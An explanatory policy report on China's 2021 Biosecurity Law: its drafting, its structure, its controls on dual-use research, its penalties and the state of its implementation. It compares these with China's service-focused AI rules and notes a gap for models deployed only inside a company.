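# China's 2021 Biosecurity Law as a comparison point for Chinese AI governance

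## How the Biosecurity Law came about and how it is organised

The Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China is a national statute of 88 articles, in force since 15 April 2021. It covers epidemics, biotechnology research, laboratories that handle pathogens, human genetic resources (tissue and cells containing human genes, and the data derived from them) and biological weapons, and treats them all as matters of national security. The Chinese term in the title, *shengwu anquan*, is broader than "biosecurity". English-speaking specialists usually distinguish biosafety, which protects people from dangerous organisms, from biosecurity, which keeps those organisms from people who would misuse them. *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* (Haynes, 2021) notes that Chinese usage combines the two, and the law accordingly covers both laboratory accidents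 and bioterrorism.

The law interests people who study Chinese AI policy because China has so far regulated AI differently, through separate rules for particular technologies and services, most of them led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In early December 2026 China still had no national AI law, though the government says it is speeding one up. Biotechnology is also a fast-moving field with commercial promise and security risks, but there the legislature added one comprehensive law on top of many older rules. Few published works compare the two regimes at length, so most of the comparison has to come from the legal texts.

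### What a law can do that a ministry's rule cannot

Chinese national legislation has three main levels. Laws come from the National People's Congress (NPC), which meets once a year, or from its Standing Committee (NPCSC), which passes most laws between those sessions. Administrative regulations come from the State Council, China's cabinet. Departmental rules come from ministries and agencies. The NPCSC passed the Biosecurity Law, while most AI-specific rules are departmental rules, the lowest of the three levels.

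A law can govern matters that lower-level rules cannot. Under Article 11 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), only a law may govern crimes and their punishment, penalties that restrict personal freedom, the expropriation of non-state property, and the basic civil and economic systems. The legislature can authorise the State Council to regulate some of these matters before a law exists, normally for no more than five years. Once the regulation has been tested in practice, the legislature should replace it with a law. It can never delegate rules on crimes and criminal punishment.

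According to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), the power to issue departmental rules originally belonged to cabinet-level departments and to regulatory agencies directly under the State Council. The 2023 amendment made clear that a national law can also give this power to other bodies, such as the State Cryptography Administration, a Communist Party entity that is only nominally a state body.

Ministries can set only low fines on their own. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalties* (2021) leaves the limit to the State Council, which set it in *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a circular on carrying out that law. Where no law or administrative regulation yet exists, a ministry may use a departmental rule to set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The limit rises to 200,000 yuan if the violation has harmed people's lives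 and health or financial security, and anything higher needs the State Council's approval. If a law already sets fines for the conduct, the ministry must stay within that law's range. Since the State Council's guiding opinions on fines, *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024), ministries also may not add a fine where a law penalises the conduct in some other way. The NPCSC has no such limit, and the heaviest fixed fine in the Biosecurity Law is 10 million yuan, a hundred times what a ministry can ordinarily set on its own.

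The power to create licences follows a similar order. Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, a law may create a licence, and where there is no law the State Council may do so. A ministry's rules can specify how an existing licence works but cannot create a new one. A regulator that wants to require a new licence for a whole class of research therefore needs a law or the State Council to create it.

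### The security doctrine in Article 3

Xi Jinping introduced the holistic national security concept in April 2014. Its central idea is that national security extends well beyond defence. Haynes lists politics, territory, the economy, culture, science and technology, information, ecology, nuclear programmes and biosecurity among the fields it covers. The doctrine also requires the state to pursue security and development together.

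Article 3 writes this doctrine into law. In the English text of the National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024), it declares biosecurity an important part of state security and requires biosecurity work to follow the holistic concept and to "coordinate development and security". It also sets out four principles: putting people first, risk prevention, classified management and collaboration between agencies. Risk prevention means acting on a danger before it does damage. Classified management means sorting activities by risk and controlling the more dangerous ones more strictly. It shapes much of the rest of the law, including the grading of research projects and laboratories.

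The official record, printed with the adopted text in the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020), shows that the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee proposed the explicit reference to the holistic concept only at the second reading, in April 2020, citing Xi's instructions. The four principles took their present short form at the third reading, after some NPCSC members had asked for more concise wording.

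### From scattered rules to one statute

Before 2020, China already had laws on animal epidemics and border quarantine, State Council regulations on genetically modified crops, and many ministry rules on biological risk. No general law connected them, and NPC deputies had been asking for one for years. During the term that ended in 2018, 154 deputies put forward five proposals for a biosecurity law, and another 214 put forward seven more at the first two sessions of the next term.

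The legislature's leadership initially gave the Biosecurity Law low priority. According to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, a page that tracks the bill's history, the 13th NPCSC's five-year legislative plan, released in September 2018, placed the bill in Category III, the lowest of three tiers. Two months later, the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the world's first gene-edited babies, and Haynes credits the international criticism that followed with raising the bill's importance. The official record partly supports this. Gao Hucheng, who presented the bill to the NPCSC, said that recent cases of biotechnology misuse had exposed a lack of penalties in Chinese law, though he did not name He's case.

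Gao chaired the NPC's Environmental Protection and Resources Conservation Committee, which led the drafting instead of a ministry. Government departments joined a leading group under the committee, and the drafters visited Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Guangdong. The health, agriculture and science ministries already had powers in the field, and the law was meant to settle the division of labour, so any of them would have had a stake in the outcome if it had written the draft. The security leadership was still involved. Gao told the NPCSC that the Central National Security Commission, the Party body at the top of the security system, had supplied the "top-level design".

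The NPCSC first considered the bill, which then had seven chapters and 75 articles, on 21 October 2019. This was before the first reported cases of COVID-19, so the pandemic cannot explain why China decided to have such a law, though it does explain how quickly the law was passed and some of its content. On 14 February 2020, three weeks after the Wuhan lockdown began, Xi called for the law to be enacted as soon as possible and for biosecurity to become part of the national security system. The bill was then placed in Category I of a special legislative plan for public health.

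The version for the second reading, on 26 April 2020, was a substantial rewrite. The Constitution and Law Committee added monitoring and early-warning duties, a ban on concealing or delaying reports of disease, and provisions on tracing the origin of outbreaks, which it said drew on problems the pandemic had exposed. It also introduced high, medium and low risk categories for biotechnology research, and removed the criminal offences that Gao's committee had written into the bill. Several NPCSC members and departments wanted all crimes kept in the Criminal Law, and the Constitution and Law Committee left the question to an amendment of that law then being prepared.

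At the third reading, on 13 October 2020, the committee raised fines again, added a statement that the state has sovereignty over China's human genetic and biological resources, and made national security review a basic part of the system. The NPCSC adopted the law on 17 October 2020, four days short of a year after the first reading. The bill still went through the three readings that are normal for a Chinese law. The law took effect on 15 April 2021, China's National Security Education Day.

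### Eight activities, ten chapters

Article 2 defines biosecurity partly as the absence of danger and partly as the state's ability to prevent and respond to biological threats. The definition also includes the stable and healthy development of biotechnology, so the industry's growth is part of security rather than a separate goal to weigh against it.

The same article applies the law to eight kinds of activity:

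1. controlling major new outbreaks of disease in people, animals and plants;
2. researching, developing and applying biotechnology;
3. managing laboratories that work with pathogens;
4. managing human genetic resources and other biological resources;
5. keeping out invasive species and protecting biodiversity;
6. dealing with microbes that have become resistant to drugs;
7. preventing bioterrorism and defending against biological weapons;
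8. any other activity related to biosecurity.

The 2019 draft listed eight kinds of activity, with bioterrorism and biological weapons as separate items and no catch-all. The final law merged those two and added an open-ended last item so that it could cover activities its drafters did not foresee.

| Chapter | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–9 | Purpose, definition, principles |
| II | 10–26 | Coordination, the eleven systems, inspection |
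| III | 27–33 | Outbreaks of disease |
| IV | 34–41 | Biotechnology research, development and use |
| V | 42–52 | Pathogen laboratories |
| VI | 53–60 | Human genetic and biological resources |
| VII | 61–65 | Bioterrorism and biological weapons |
| VIII | 66–71 | Funding, infrastructure, staff and stockpiles |
| IX | 72–84 | Legal liability |
| X | 85–88 | Definitions, secrecy, the military, effective date |

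The chapters do not match the eight activities one for one. Drug resistance has a single article in the chapter on outbreaks, and invasive species have one in the chapter on resources. Gao explained in 2019 that the bill concentrated on risks centred on biotechnology and covered invasive species only in general terms, because they could be the subject of a separate law. Article 87 leaves the biosecurity activities of the armed forces to the Central Military Commission, which is to write separate rules based on the same principles.

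Much of the law's text is general. Haynes complains that it resembles "a strategy document or list of priorities" more than an enforceable law, which is a fair description of at least the early chapters, but the generality was deliberate. When NPCSC members asked in October 2020 for more detail on risk control, the Constitution and Law Committee replied that this was a foundational law for the field, meant to set out institutions and basic systems, and that specialised laws, regulations and rules could fill in the rest. The weakness of this approach is that much depends on whether the State Council and the ministries supply that detail.

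### Who coordinates, and who has the powers

Articles 10 to 13 set out the institutions responsible for biosecurity, starting at the top of the Party. Article 10 of the National People's Congress' *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) assigns decisions on strategy and major policy, and coordination of the most important matters, to what the English version calls a "central leading body for national security". The law does not name this body, but the phrase refers to the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs.

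That body sets up the next layer, the National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism. Article 11 lists its members as the departments for health, agriculture, science and technology, and foreign affairs, and the relevant military organs, though the Chinese wording allows for other departments. The members jointly assess the national biosecurity situation and advance biosecurity work. An office handles routine business, but the law does not specify which ministry hosts it. An expert committee under Article 12 advises on strategy and policy, while individual ministries set up technical panels for their own sectors.

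Each province must also establish a coordination mechanism. The drafters added both this requirement and the national office at the third reading, after calls to strengthen local responsibility. Under Article 13, local governments are responsible for biosecurity in their areas, and residents' and villagers' committees assist them.

The law gives the national coordination mechanism no power to issue licences, carry out inspections or impose fines, so Haynes overstates its role in describing it as a new enforcement entity. Those powers stay with the individual departments rather than a single biosecurity regulator. Articles 25 and 26 let the relevant departments of governments at county level and above enter premises, copy records, seal sites and seize equipment. These departments must also record violations in a national credit information platform. Gao called the design departmental management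 under a coordination mechanism, in which each ministry runs its sector and the mechanism handles disputes and cross-sector problems.

### The eleven systems

Articles 14 to 24 set up eleven standing systems that apply across the whole field, whatever the source of the risk.

Four of them concern information. The coordination mechanism organises a national network for monitoring and early warning (Article 14) and regular investigations and assessments of risk (Article 15). Departments must also carry out their own assessments when monitoring or a tip-off points to a possible risk, when they draw up a control list, or when an outbreak occurs. They feed their data into one national platform (Article 16). Under Article 17, members of the mechanism release major information to the public, such as warnings and the findings of investigations, and other departments and local governments release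 the rest. The article also forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false biosecurity information.

Another three let the government decide what needs control and how much. The State Council and its departments publish and update lists of sensitive materials, equipment, technologies and activities (Article 18). They also write technical standards, which the mechanism keeps consistent across sectors (Article 19). Under Article 20, State Council departments conduct security reviews of any major matter or activity in the biological field that affects, or may affect, national security. The article is two sentences long and sets no threshold, procedure or deadline. It replaced two narrower reviews in the second draft, one for foreign-funded pathogen laboratories and one for sending human genetic information abroad, so the final law grants a much broader power with less detail about its use.

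Article 21 requires emergency plans and drills at national and local levels and allows the armed forces to take part in emergency responses on the orders of the Central Military Commission. Under Article 22, the coordination mechanism investigates major outbreaks and unexplained incidents, traces their source and assesses their effects.

The last two systems operate at the border. Animals, plants, their products and high-risk biological agents need national clearance when they enter China for the first time or after a suspension (Article 23). If a serious incident happens abroad, customs officers can step up checks and suspend the entry of people and goods, and the authorities can temporarily close ports and borders with the State Council's approval (Article 24).

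### The amendment of April 2024

The NPCSC has amended the law once, on 26 April 2024, with immediate effect. In the NPC Observer newsletter *April 2024*, Changhao (2024) describes this as a technical change that moved regulatory authority over human genetic resources from the Ministry of Science and Technology to the National Health Commission. UNEP's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, an entry in a United Nations database of environmental law, lists Articles 54, 56, 57 and 80 among the changed provisions. These articles cover surveys of genetic resources, approval to collect, store or export them, reports before sharing the data with foreigners, and penalties for foreign organisations.

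The change to the law followed a reorganisation already under way. Jiang and Cui (2024), in *Caixin Weekly*, trace the move to the reform plan announced at the NPC's session in March 2023, which transferred the centre that had housed the genetic resources office from the science ministry to the health commission. Because the 2020 text had assigned these powers to the science department by name, the legislature had to amend it to match the new arrangement. The science ministry still has a seat in the coordination mechanism under Article 11.

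The National Health Commission has since drafted its own detailed rules, the *人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则（征求意见稿）*, for public comment. The draft puts the commission in charge of national surveys, licences, inspections and penalties, and cites both the Biosecurity Law and the State Council's regulation on human genetic resources as its authority.

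## What the law requires of dual-use biological research, and how far it has been carried out

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but its results, materials or methods could also help someone cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus passes between mammals might help both vaccine designers and bioterrorists. The Biosecurity Law does not define dual-use research, and its chapters on biotechnology and laboratories do not use the term. It regulates such research indirectly, through risk classes for projects, lists of sensitive goods and permits for the most dangerous work.

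Chinese law defines dual-use *items* in the State Council's 2024 export control regulations. The definition, quoted in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* (Zhang, 2026), covers goods, technologies and services with both civil and military uses, especially those that could be used in weapons of mass destruction. Those regulations deal with exports, so the main controls on an experiment conducted entirely within a Chinese laboratory are in the Biosecurity Law and the rules issued under it.

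In 2012, the United States took a narrower approach with a federal policy on "dual use research of concern", which listed 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2021, *Advances in Synthetic Biology and Biosafety Governance*). American researchers could check a project against these two lists, whereas Chinese researchers have to judge how much harm a project could do.

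### From risk class to permission

Articles 34 and 35 apply to every project. In the English text from the National People's Congress, Article 34 prohibits biotechnology activities that may threaten public health, damage living resources or threaten biodiversity, and requires all other biotechnology activities to follow ethical principles. Article 35 makes the organisation doing the work responsible for its safety, including training, follow-up inspections and regular reports.

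Article 36 divides research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The science, health and agriculture ministries must write the standards and directories that assign projects to these classes. They could count deliberate misuse as a source of potential harm, but the article does not require it. A project that is safe to carry out could therefore be classed as low risk even if its published method would help an attacker.

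Under Article 37, researchers must identify the class of their own project, watch for changes in the risk and respond in time. Watching for changes matters a great deal in dual-use work, because the danger may come from an unexpected result. The article does not specify what researchers must do when a project moves up a class.

Article 38 also requires organisations running medium-risk or high-risk projects to assess the risks and prepare a risk control plan and an emergency plan. They must either obtain approval or file the project with the authorities, "in accordance with law". Approval requires an official's consent, while filing only registers the project. The article does not specify which risk class needs approval and which needs only filing, so how strict the system is depends on other rules.

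Article 38 allows only legal persons established in China to do this work, which excludes private individuals. Xue and Shang (2022), in *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity*, conclude that it also excludes foreign investors without Chinese legal-person status. But a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary seems to qualify under the article's wording. Article 56 bars institutions that foreigners have set up or control from collecting Chinese genetic resources, and Article 38 contains no similar exclusion.

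Article 39 requires anyone who buys or imports "important equipment and special biological factors" on a control list to register the purchase, so that officials can trace it, and to report it to the relevant State Council department. Individuals may not buy or hold listed items. The article does not require organisations to get permission before each purchase.

Article 40 requires clinical research on new biomedical technologies to pass ethical review and take place in a suitably equipped medical institution. Only qualified medical professionals may carry out procedures on participants. Article 41 requires government departments to keep evaluating biotechnology after it comes into use and to act if they find a risk.

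### Laboratories and weapons

The law has a second grading system for pathogens. Article 43 classifies microbes by how infectious they are and how much harm they do, and Article 45 grades laboratories by their level of protection. A laboratory may not run an experiment that the national pathogen lists reserve for higher-grade laboratories. The State Council's 2004 regulation on pathogen laboratories sorts microbes into four groups and treats the top two as highly pathogenic.

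Setting up a laboratory requires approval or filing, and individuals may not set one up or experiment on pathogens themselves (Article 44). Article 46 requires experiments on highly pathogenic microbes to take place in a high-level laboratory, with approval from a health or agriculture department at provincial level or above. It also requires approval for certain work on pathogens that have never appeared in China or that the country has declared eradicated. Articles 47 to 50, on daily operation, make the institution's legal representative and the laboratory director responsible for safety and require the institution to report leaks, losses and thefts. They also put high-level laboratories under police supervision and require the director's permission for each person who enters.

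These controls work best for organisms that officials already know. Xue and Shang point out that synthetic biology can produce organisms increasingly unlike any known agent, so the risk is harder to judge from the starting materials. For such work, the general classes in Article 36 matter more than the pathogen lists.

Chapter VII covers deliberate harm. Article 61 of the National People's Congress text prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons, and from inciting, financing or helping others to acquire them. Article 62 requires State Council departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or to make weapons. Under Article 63, civilian departments and military bodies monitor how people obtain, make, transfer, release, import and export these items. Scientists with a peaceful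 purpose do not break the weapons ban, so only the lists and monitoring in this chapter affect ordinary research.

### One project, step by step

A research institute established in China that wants to study a highly pathogenic virus first identifies the project's risk class. The science ministry sorted research into three classes in measures it issued in 2017, before the law existed. According to Zhang, those measures put work on highly pathogenic microbes in the top class.

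The institute then assesses the risks, writes its two plans, and either applies for approval or files a record of the project. It also needs a laboratory of the right grade and separate permission from the provincial health or agriculture department to run the experiment. If it buys equipment on a control list, it registers and reports the purchase.

Once the work begins, the institute reports on the experiments to the department that approved them. If a sample leaks or goes missing, the institute follows its emergency plan and reports the incident. If the results suggest that the virus could become more dangerous than expected, the institute must respond promptly, but Articles 34 to 50 do not specify whether it has to stop or apply again. They also contain nothing on publication, one of the main ways dual-use knowledge spreads. The law's last chapter has only a general provision on state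 secrets.

### Penalties

The fines vary a good deal, and not always in line with the danger.

| Article | Conduct | Fine on the offender | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Biotechnology work that the state prohibits | 1–10 million yuan, or 10–20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million | Order to stop; confiscation of gains, data and equipment; possible suspension and loss of licences |
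| 75 | Research that ignores the national safety norms | 20,000–200,000 yuan, optional at first | Order to correct and a warning; order to stop if the offender refuses or causes serious consequences |
| 76 | Pathogen experiments in too low a laboratory, or without the required approval | None | Order to stop; destruction or surrender of the microbes; a warning; dismissals if serious consequences follow |
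| 77 | Putting used laboratory animals on the market | 200,000–1 million yuan, or 5–10 times the illegal gains if these reach 200,000 | Confiscation of gains; loss of permits in serious cases |
| 78 | Unregistered purchases of listed items; individuals who buy or hold them, set up pathogen laboratories or run experiments; unauthorised entry to high-level laboratories | 100,000–1 million yuan, optional | Order to correct; confiscation of gains; a warning |

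Under Article 74, a firm that earned 3 million yuan from prohibited research would be fined 10 to 20 times that amount, or 30 to 60 million yuan (roughly $4.5 million to $9 million), because its gains exceed 1 million yuan. The authorities would also confiscate the 3 million, bringing the total to between 33 and 63 million yuan. Each person responsible would be fined a further 100,000 to 200,000 yuan and banned from the relevant work for ten years or for life.

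A university laboratory that earned nothing from the same research would face a fine in the fixed range of 1 to 10 million yuan. The professional ban may well be the stronger deterrent for academic scientists, who rarely profit directly from an experiment.

No article of the Biosecurity Law sets a specific penalty for starting a medium-risk or high-risk project without the approval or filing that Article 38 requires. Officials could treat this as a breach of the safety norms, which carries a fine of at most 200,000 yuan, or as prohibited work, which carries a fine of at least 1 million yuan. Article 83 lets other laws and administrative regulations apply where the law provides no liability of its own, but one of them would have to cover the conduct.

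Article 82 leaves the punishment of crimes to the Criminal Law. An amendment to that law, in force since March 2021, added three groups of offences, which Zhang lists as illegally collecting or smuggling human genetic resources, implanting gene-edited or cloned embryos, and illegally introducing or releasing invasive species. Implanting an edited embryo is punishable by up to seven years in prison. None of the three is aimed at research that makes a pathogen more dangerous, though spreading infectious disease strains has been an offence under the Criminal Law since 1997.

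### Which rules exist by late 2026

The classification of research, on which the rest of Chapter IV depends, has had the least visible follow-up. Zhang's tables of rules issued up to 2025 include no new risk standards under Article 36 and no control list under Article 39, and his chart of the current framework still includes the 2017 measures. An institute classifying a project in 2026 would therefore probably start from those measures, a ministry rule older than the law. Xue and Shang consider them weak because they state principles and lack effective punishments.

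A stronger replacement for the 2017 measures has been pending for years. The science ministry drafted a regulation on the safety of biotechnology research and development after the gene-edited babies case, and asked for public comments in March 2019. According to Li and colleagues, prosecutors in that case had struggled to find a law that applied. As a State Council regulation, the replacement could carry heavier penalties than the 2017 measures, and it would be an obvious place to set out the approval procedure that Article 38 leaves open.

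The regulation seems to have still been a draft in late 2026. Xue and Shang listed it as "coming soon" in 2022, and Zhang mentions it only among the drafts of 2019. The State Council's plan for 2026, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 24 regulations to write or revise and dozens more in preparation, but not this one. The plan also allows for unnamed projects on national security, so work on the regulation may be continuing. A March 2026 report from the Asia Centre for Health Security (Asia CHS) describes the regulation as if it were already in force, but the only document it cites is the 2019 request for comments.

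The ministries have been much more active in other areas. The health commission updated its list of human pathogens in 2023, and in 2025 it replaced its 2006 measures on approving experiments with highly pathogenic microbes. The State Council's 2024 export regulations merged four older sets of rules for biological, chemical, nuclear and missile-related goods. Their control list covers pathogens, toxins, genetic material, genetically modified organisms, and related equipment and technology.

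The rules on human genetic resources are also complete. The health commission issued the final version of its detailed rules on 11 November 2026, with immediate effect, as Xinhua (2026) reported in *新修订《人类遗传资源管理条例实施细则》公布*. They have 61 articles and replace the science ministry's 2023 rules. Enforcement in this area has also been serious. Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026) describes how Guangzhou customs broke up a smuggling network in 2025 that had exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women and made over 30 million yuan. Courts dealt with the cases under the 2021 criminal amendment, according to Zhang.

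Before 2020, most of these areas already had detailed rules and a ministry or customs authority experienced in applying them. Dual-use research across biotechnology had only the 2017 measures and a draft. The leadership also seems to regard the work as unfinished. In October 2026 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for better laws in frontier fields including biotechnology, as Jiemian (2026) reported in *中办、国办：推动健全人工智能、生物技术等前沿领域法律法规*.

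### Approval, filing and two deaths

Clinical research is a practical test of how much the choice between approval and filing matters. A State Council regulation on new biomedical technologies took effect on 1 May 2026. That summer the public learned that two children had died after taking part in gene-editing studies.

*基因编辑走向临床，五道监管防线亟待“加固”* (Xiao Peng, 2026), a commentary in *China Science Daily*, explains that such research could follow either of two routes when the deaths occurred. A trial meant to win approval for a new drug went to the national drug regulator, which had 60 days to object. A study that doctors started themselves could get all its clearances from the hospital's own ethics committee, which answered to the hospital. Some high-risk research took the second route because it was easier.

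The new regulation requires hospitals to file such studies and report on them regularly. It requires approval only later, before a technology enters medical use. For five years after approval, only qualified institutions that took part in the research may use a high-risk technology. Xiao welcomes this but argues that filing is weaker than review before a study starts. He also wants rules on public disclosure. Both deaths became public through the media, one after sixteen months and the other after about a year. Researchers must report such events to regulators, but there is no common standard or deadline for telling the public.

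These were failures of patient protection, and no pathogen escaped, but they weaken one argument for the system's success. Zhang wrote in June 2026 that China had seen no severe biosecurity incident involving medical technology, such as human gene editing, since the law's adoption. Both deaths had happened by then, or nearly so, and the system had kept them out of view.

### Is the law too vague?

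The 2004 regulation and a series of ministry rules already covered laboratories in detail, and ministries have since updated several of them. This weakens Haynes's 2021 complaint that the law did not set out laboratory safety procedures or containment principles. His more general doubt, that good rules on paper guarantee good results, is harder to answer, because the disease-warning system China rebuilt after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 still failed to work as expected at the start of COVID-19.

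By 2023, criticism had shifted to the missing rules. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a paper on the ethics of biomedical research in China, noted that subordinate laws, implementing rules and enforcement measures had not yet been issued. The clinical regulation and the new export and laboratory rules fill part of this gap, but the biotechnology research regulation does not seem to have been issued.

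Overlap between ministries' responsibilities is harder to fix. According to Xue and Shang, the agriculture ministry handles crops, the health commission handles medicine and the science ministry handles basic research. A single engineered microbe might have uses in all three fields. Xue and Shang expect the ministries to write overlapping or even conflicting rules, and they doubt that the coordination mechanism's office, which is under the health commission, has the rank to settle disputes.

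On paper, the law is strict with amateur scientists. It bars individuals from medium-risk and high-risk projects, from buying listed equipment and from pathogen experiments, so the complaint that the rules neglect amateurs needs some qualification. But the law provides no way to find people who work outside institutions or to involve them in discussions about safety. The equipment ban also covers only items on the control lists, so individuals may freely buy anything else.

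Zhang's criticisms are about enforcement and openness. Many provisions require researchers to follow ethical principles without explaining them, and the national guidelines that add detail come from an expert committee without regulatory powers. High-level laboratories submit their self-inspection results to the authorities online, but no law requires officials to publish detailed findings from each inspection. Zhang proposes a separate law on biotechnology research and application, covering ethical review, risk assessment, classified supervision, filing and accountability. Chapter IV of the Biosecurity Law already covers several of those subjects, so he seems to think the chapter has not been enough.

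The law also has defenders. Xue and Shang themselves credit it with requiring attention to risk before and after a project. Asia CHS, whose author works in China, argues that the remaining problems "do not indicate shortcomings" and are a natural part of refining a growing system. This argument is reasonable for overlapping ministries and the rapid growth of high-level laboratories, which are problems in other countries too. It is less convincing for the research safety regulation, which went out for comment in 2019 and would give medium-risk and high-risk projects a clear procedure.

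## How China's AI rules differ from the Biosecurity Law, part by part

China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a lawyers' guide to the rules as of 2026, calls these narrow rules "small-incision." They build on older cybersecurity and data laws.

### The AI rules in order

The first rules in the series, in force since 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, posts or products a user sees. Users can turn off personalised recommendations. Services able to influence public opinion must file their algorithms with the CAC and complete a security assessment. Several later rules reuse this filing system.

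Rules on deep synthesis, meaning AI that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, took effect in 2023. They require providers to verify users' real names and label synthetic content. The CAC and six other departments then issued the generative AI measures, in force since 15 August 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, make providers responsible for what their services produce. Article 4 opens with the "Core Socialist Values" and a long list of banned political content, and also covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

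Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content must carry a visible label and another in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard specifies the format. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that platforms distributing the content must check the labels.

Two more sets of rules took effect in 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments introduced ethics reviews for AI research and development, which Legal 500 dates to March. Since July, rules on human-like interactive services have covered AI companions that offer continuing emotional contact. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they must step in when a user is in severe distress. Rules on digital virtual humans were still in draft when Legal 500 described them. The government had issued a policy document in May on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little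 supervision, but no dedicated rules.

In October 2025 the NPCSC also added an article on AI to a national law, the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 took effect on 1 January 2026 and commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, notes that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no binding duties for developers. Article 20 resembles the opening articles of the Biosecurity Law, without the chapters of duties and penalties that follow them.

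Technical standards supply much of the detail in China's AI rules. Mandatory standards bind companies, and regulators often refer to recommended ones when they judge compliance. In September 2025 the market regulator counted 30 national AI standards issued and 84 in development, according to HSF Kramer. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also publishes a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, now in its third edition. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 wrote the latest edition under the CAC's guidance, so the framework gives some indication of the CAC's concerns.

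### Six points of comparison

This table is based on the texts of the Biosecurity Law and the generative AI measures, and on Legal 500's account of the other AI rules.

| Point | Biosecurity Law | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legal level | One law from the NPCSC | Mostly rules from ministries and agencies, resting on cybersecurity, data and privacy laws |
| Coordination | A Party security body and a mechanism of ministries; individual departments enforce | The CAC leads and enforces; other departments act in their own sectors |
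| Trigger | Research, laboratories, materials and genetic resources | Mainly a service offered to the public; ethics review also covers research |
| Risk classes | High, medium or low by potential harm; separate grades for pathogens and laboratories | No single scale; influence on opinion, type of service and number of users all count |
| Control before starting | Approval or filing for medium-risk and high-risk research | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion; expert ethics review for three kinds of research |
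| Penalties | Fines of up to 10 million yuan or 20 times the gains; bans from the field | Mostly penalties in other laws; otherwise warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

The difference in legal level helps explain the difference in controls. A ministry cannot create a new licence on its own, and the generative AI measures do not create one. Article 23 only restates that providers must obtain any permit that a law or administrative regulation already requires. Article 17 instead requires a security assessment and algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Companies must complete these steps before launch, according to Legal 500, so filing may feel much like applying for approval.

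Although China has no comprehensive AI law, coordination is in some ways more concentrated for AI than for biosecurity. Unlike the biosecurity coordination mechanism, the CAC has powers of its own. It writes most of the AI rules, runs the filing system and leads enforcement campaigns. The industry ministry and several other agencies supervise ethics review, while the market regulator handles misleading advertising and the police deal with fraud.

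In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, criticises the arrangement for poor coordination and unclear authority. The security leadership also shows signs of concern. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for swiftly setting up a comprehensive system to control AI risks.

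The two regimes also measure risk differently. The Biosecurity Law classifies research by potential harm, so even a two-person project with no customers can belong in the highest class. Article 3 of the generative AI measures calls for "graded management by category" but doesn't define the grades. Most of the thresholds in China's AI rules are based on how many people a service reaches. For example, a companion service has to submit a safety assessment once it passes a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

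TC260 has tried to develop a broader scale. Its 2025 framework introduced principles for grading AI risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the European standards project SESEC. TC260 also published an emergency guide that sorts AI incidents, such as harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks on a model, into four levels of severity, from general to especially major. These levels apply once an incident has occurred, whereas the biosecurity classes apply beforehand.

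The generative AI measures set no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators apply the penalties in the cybersecurity, data security, personal information and science laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, well above the largest fixed fine in the Biosecurity Law. But that fine is for misusing personal data, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The measures also have no equivalent of the Biosecurity Law's ten-year and lifetime bans for the people responsible.

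Most of the visible AI enforcement consists of removals. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the authorities took down more than 3,500 AI products and over 960,000 pieces of content, according to HSF Kramer. The targets of another campaign in April 2026 included companies that had failed to file.

### A powerful model that stays inside the company

Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use a model throughout its own business without being covered by the measures.

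Suppose a Chinese company trains a model that is unusually good at writing software and planning scientific work, and lets only its own staff use it. The generative AI measures do not apply. By Legal 500's description, the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis, labelling and companions do not apply either, because they are aimed at online services and the content they spread. The company must still secure its networks under the Cybersecurity Law and protect its data under the Data Security Law, and the privacy law also applies if the training data include personal information. These duties depend on the company's data and computers, so they would be much the same for a weak model.

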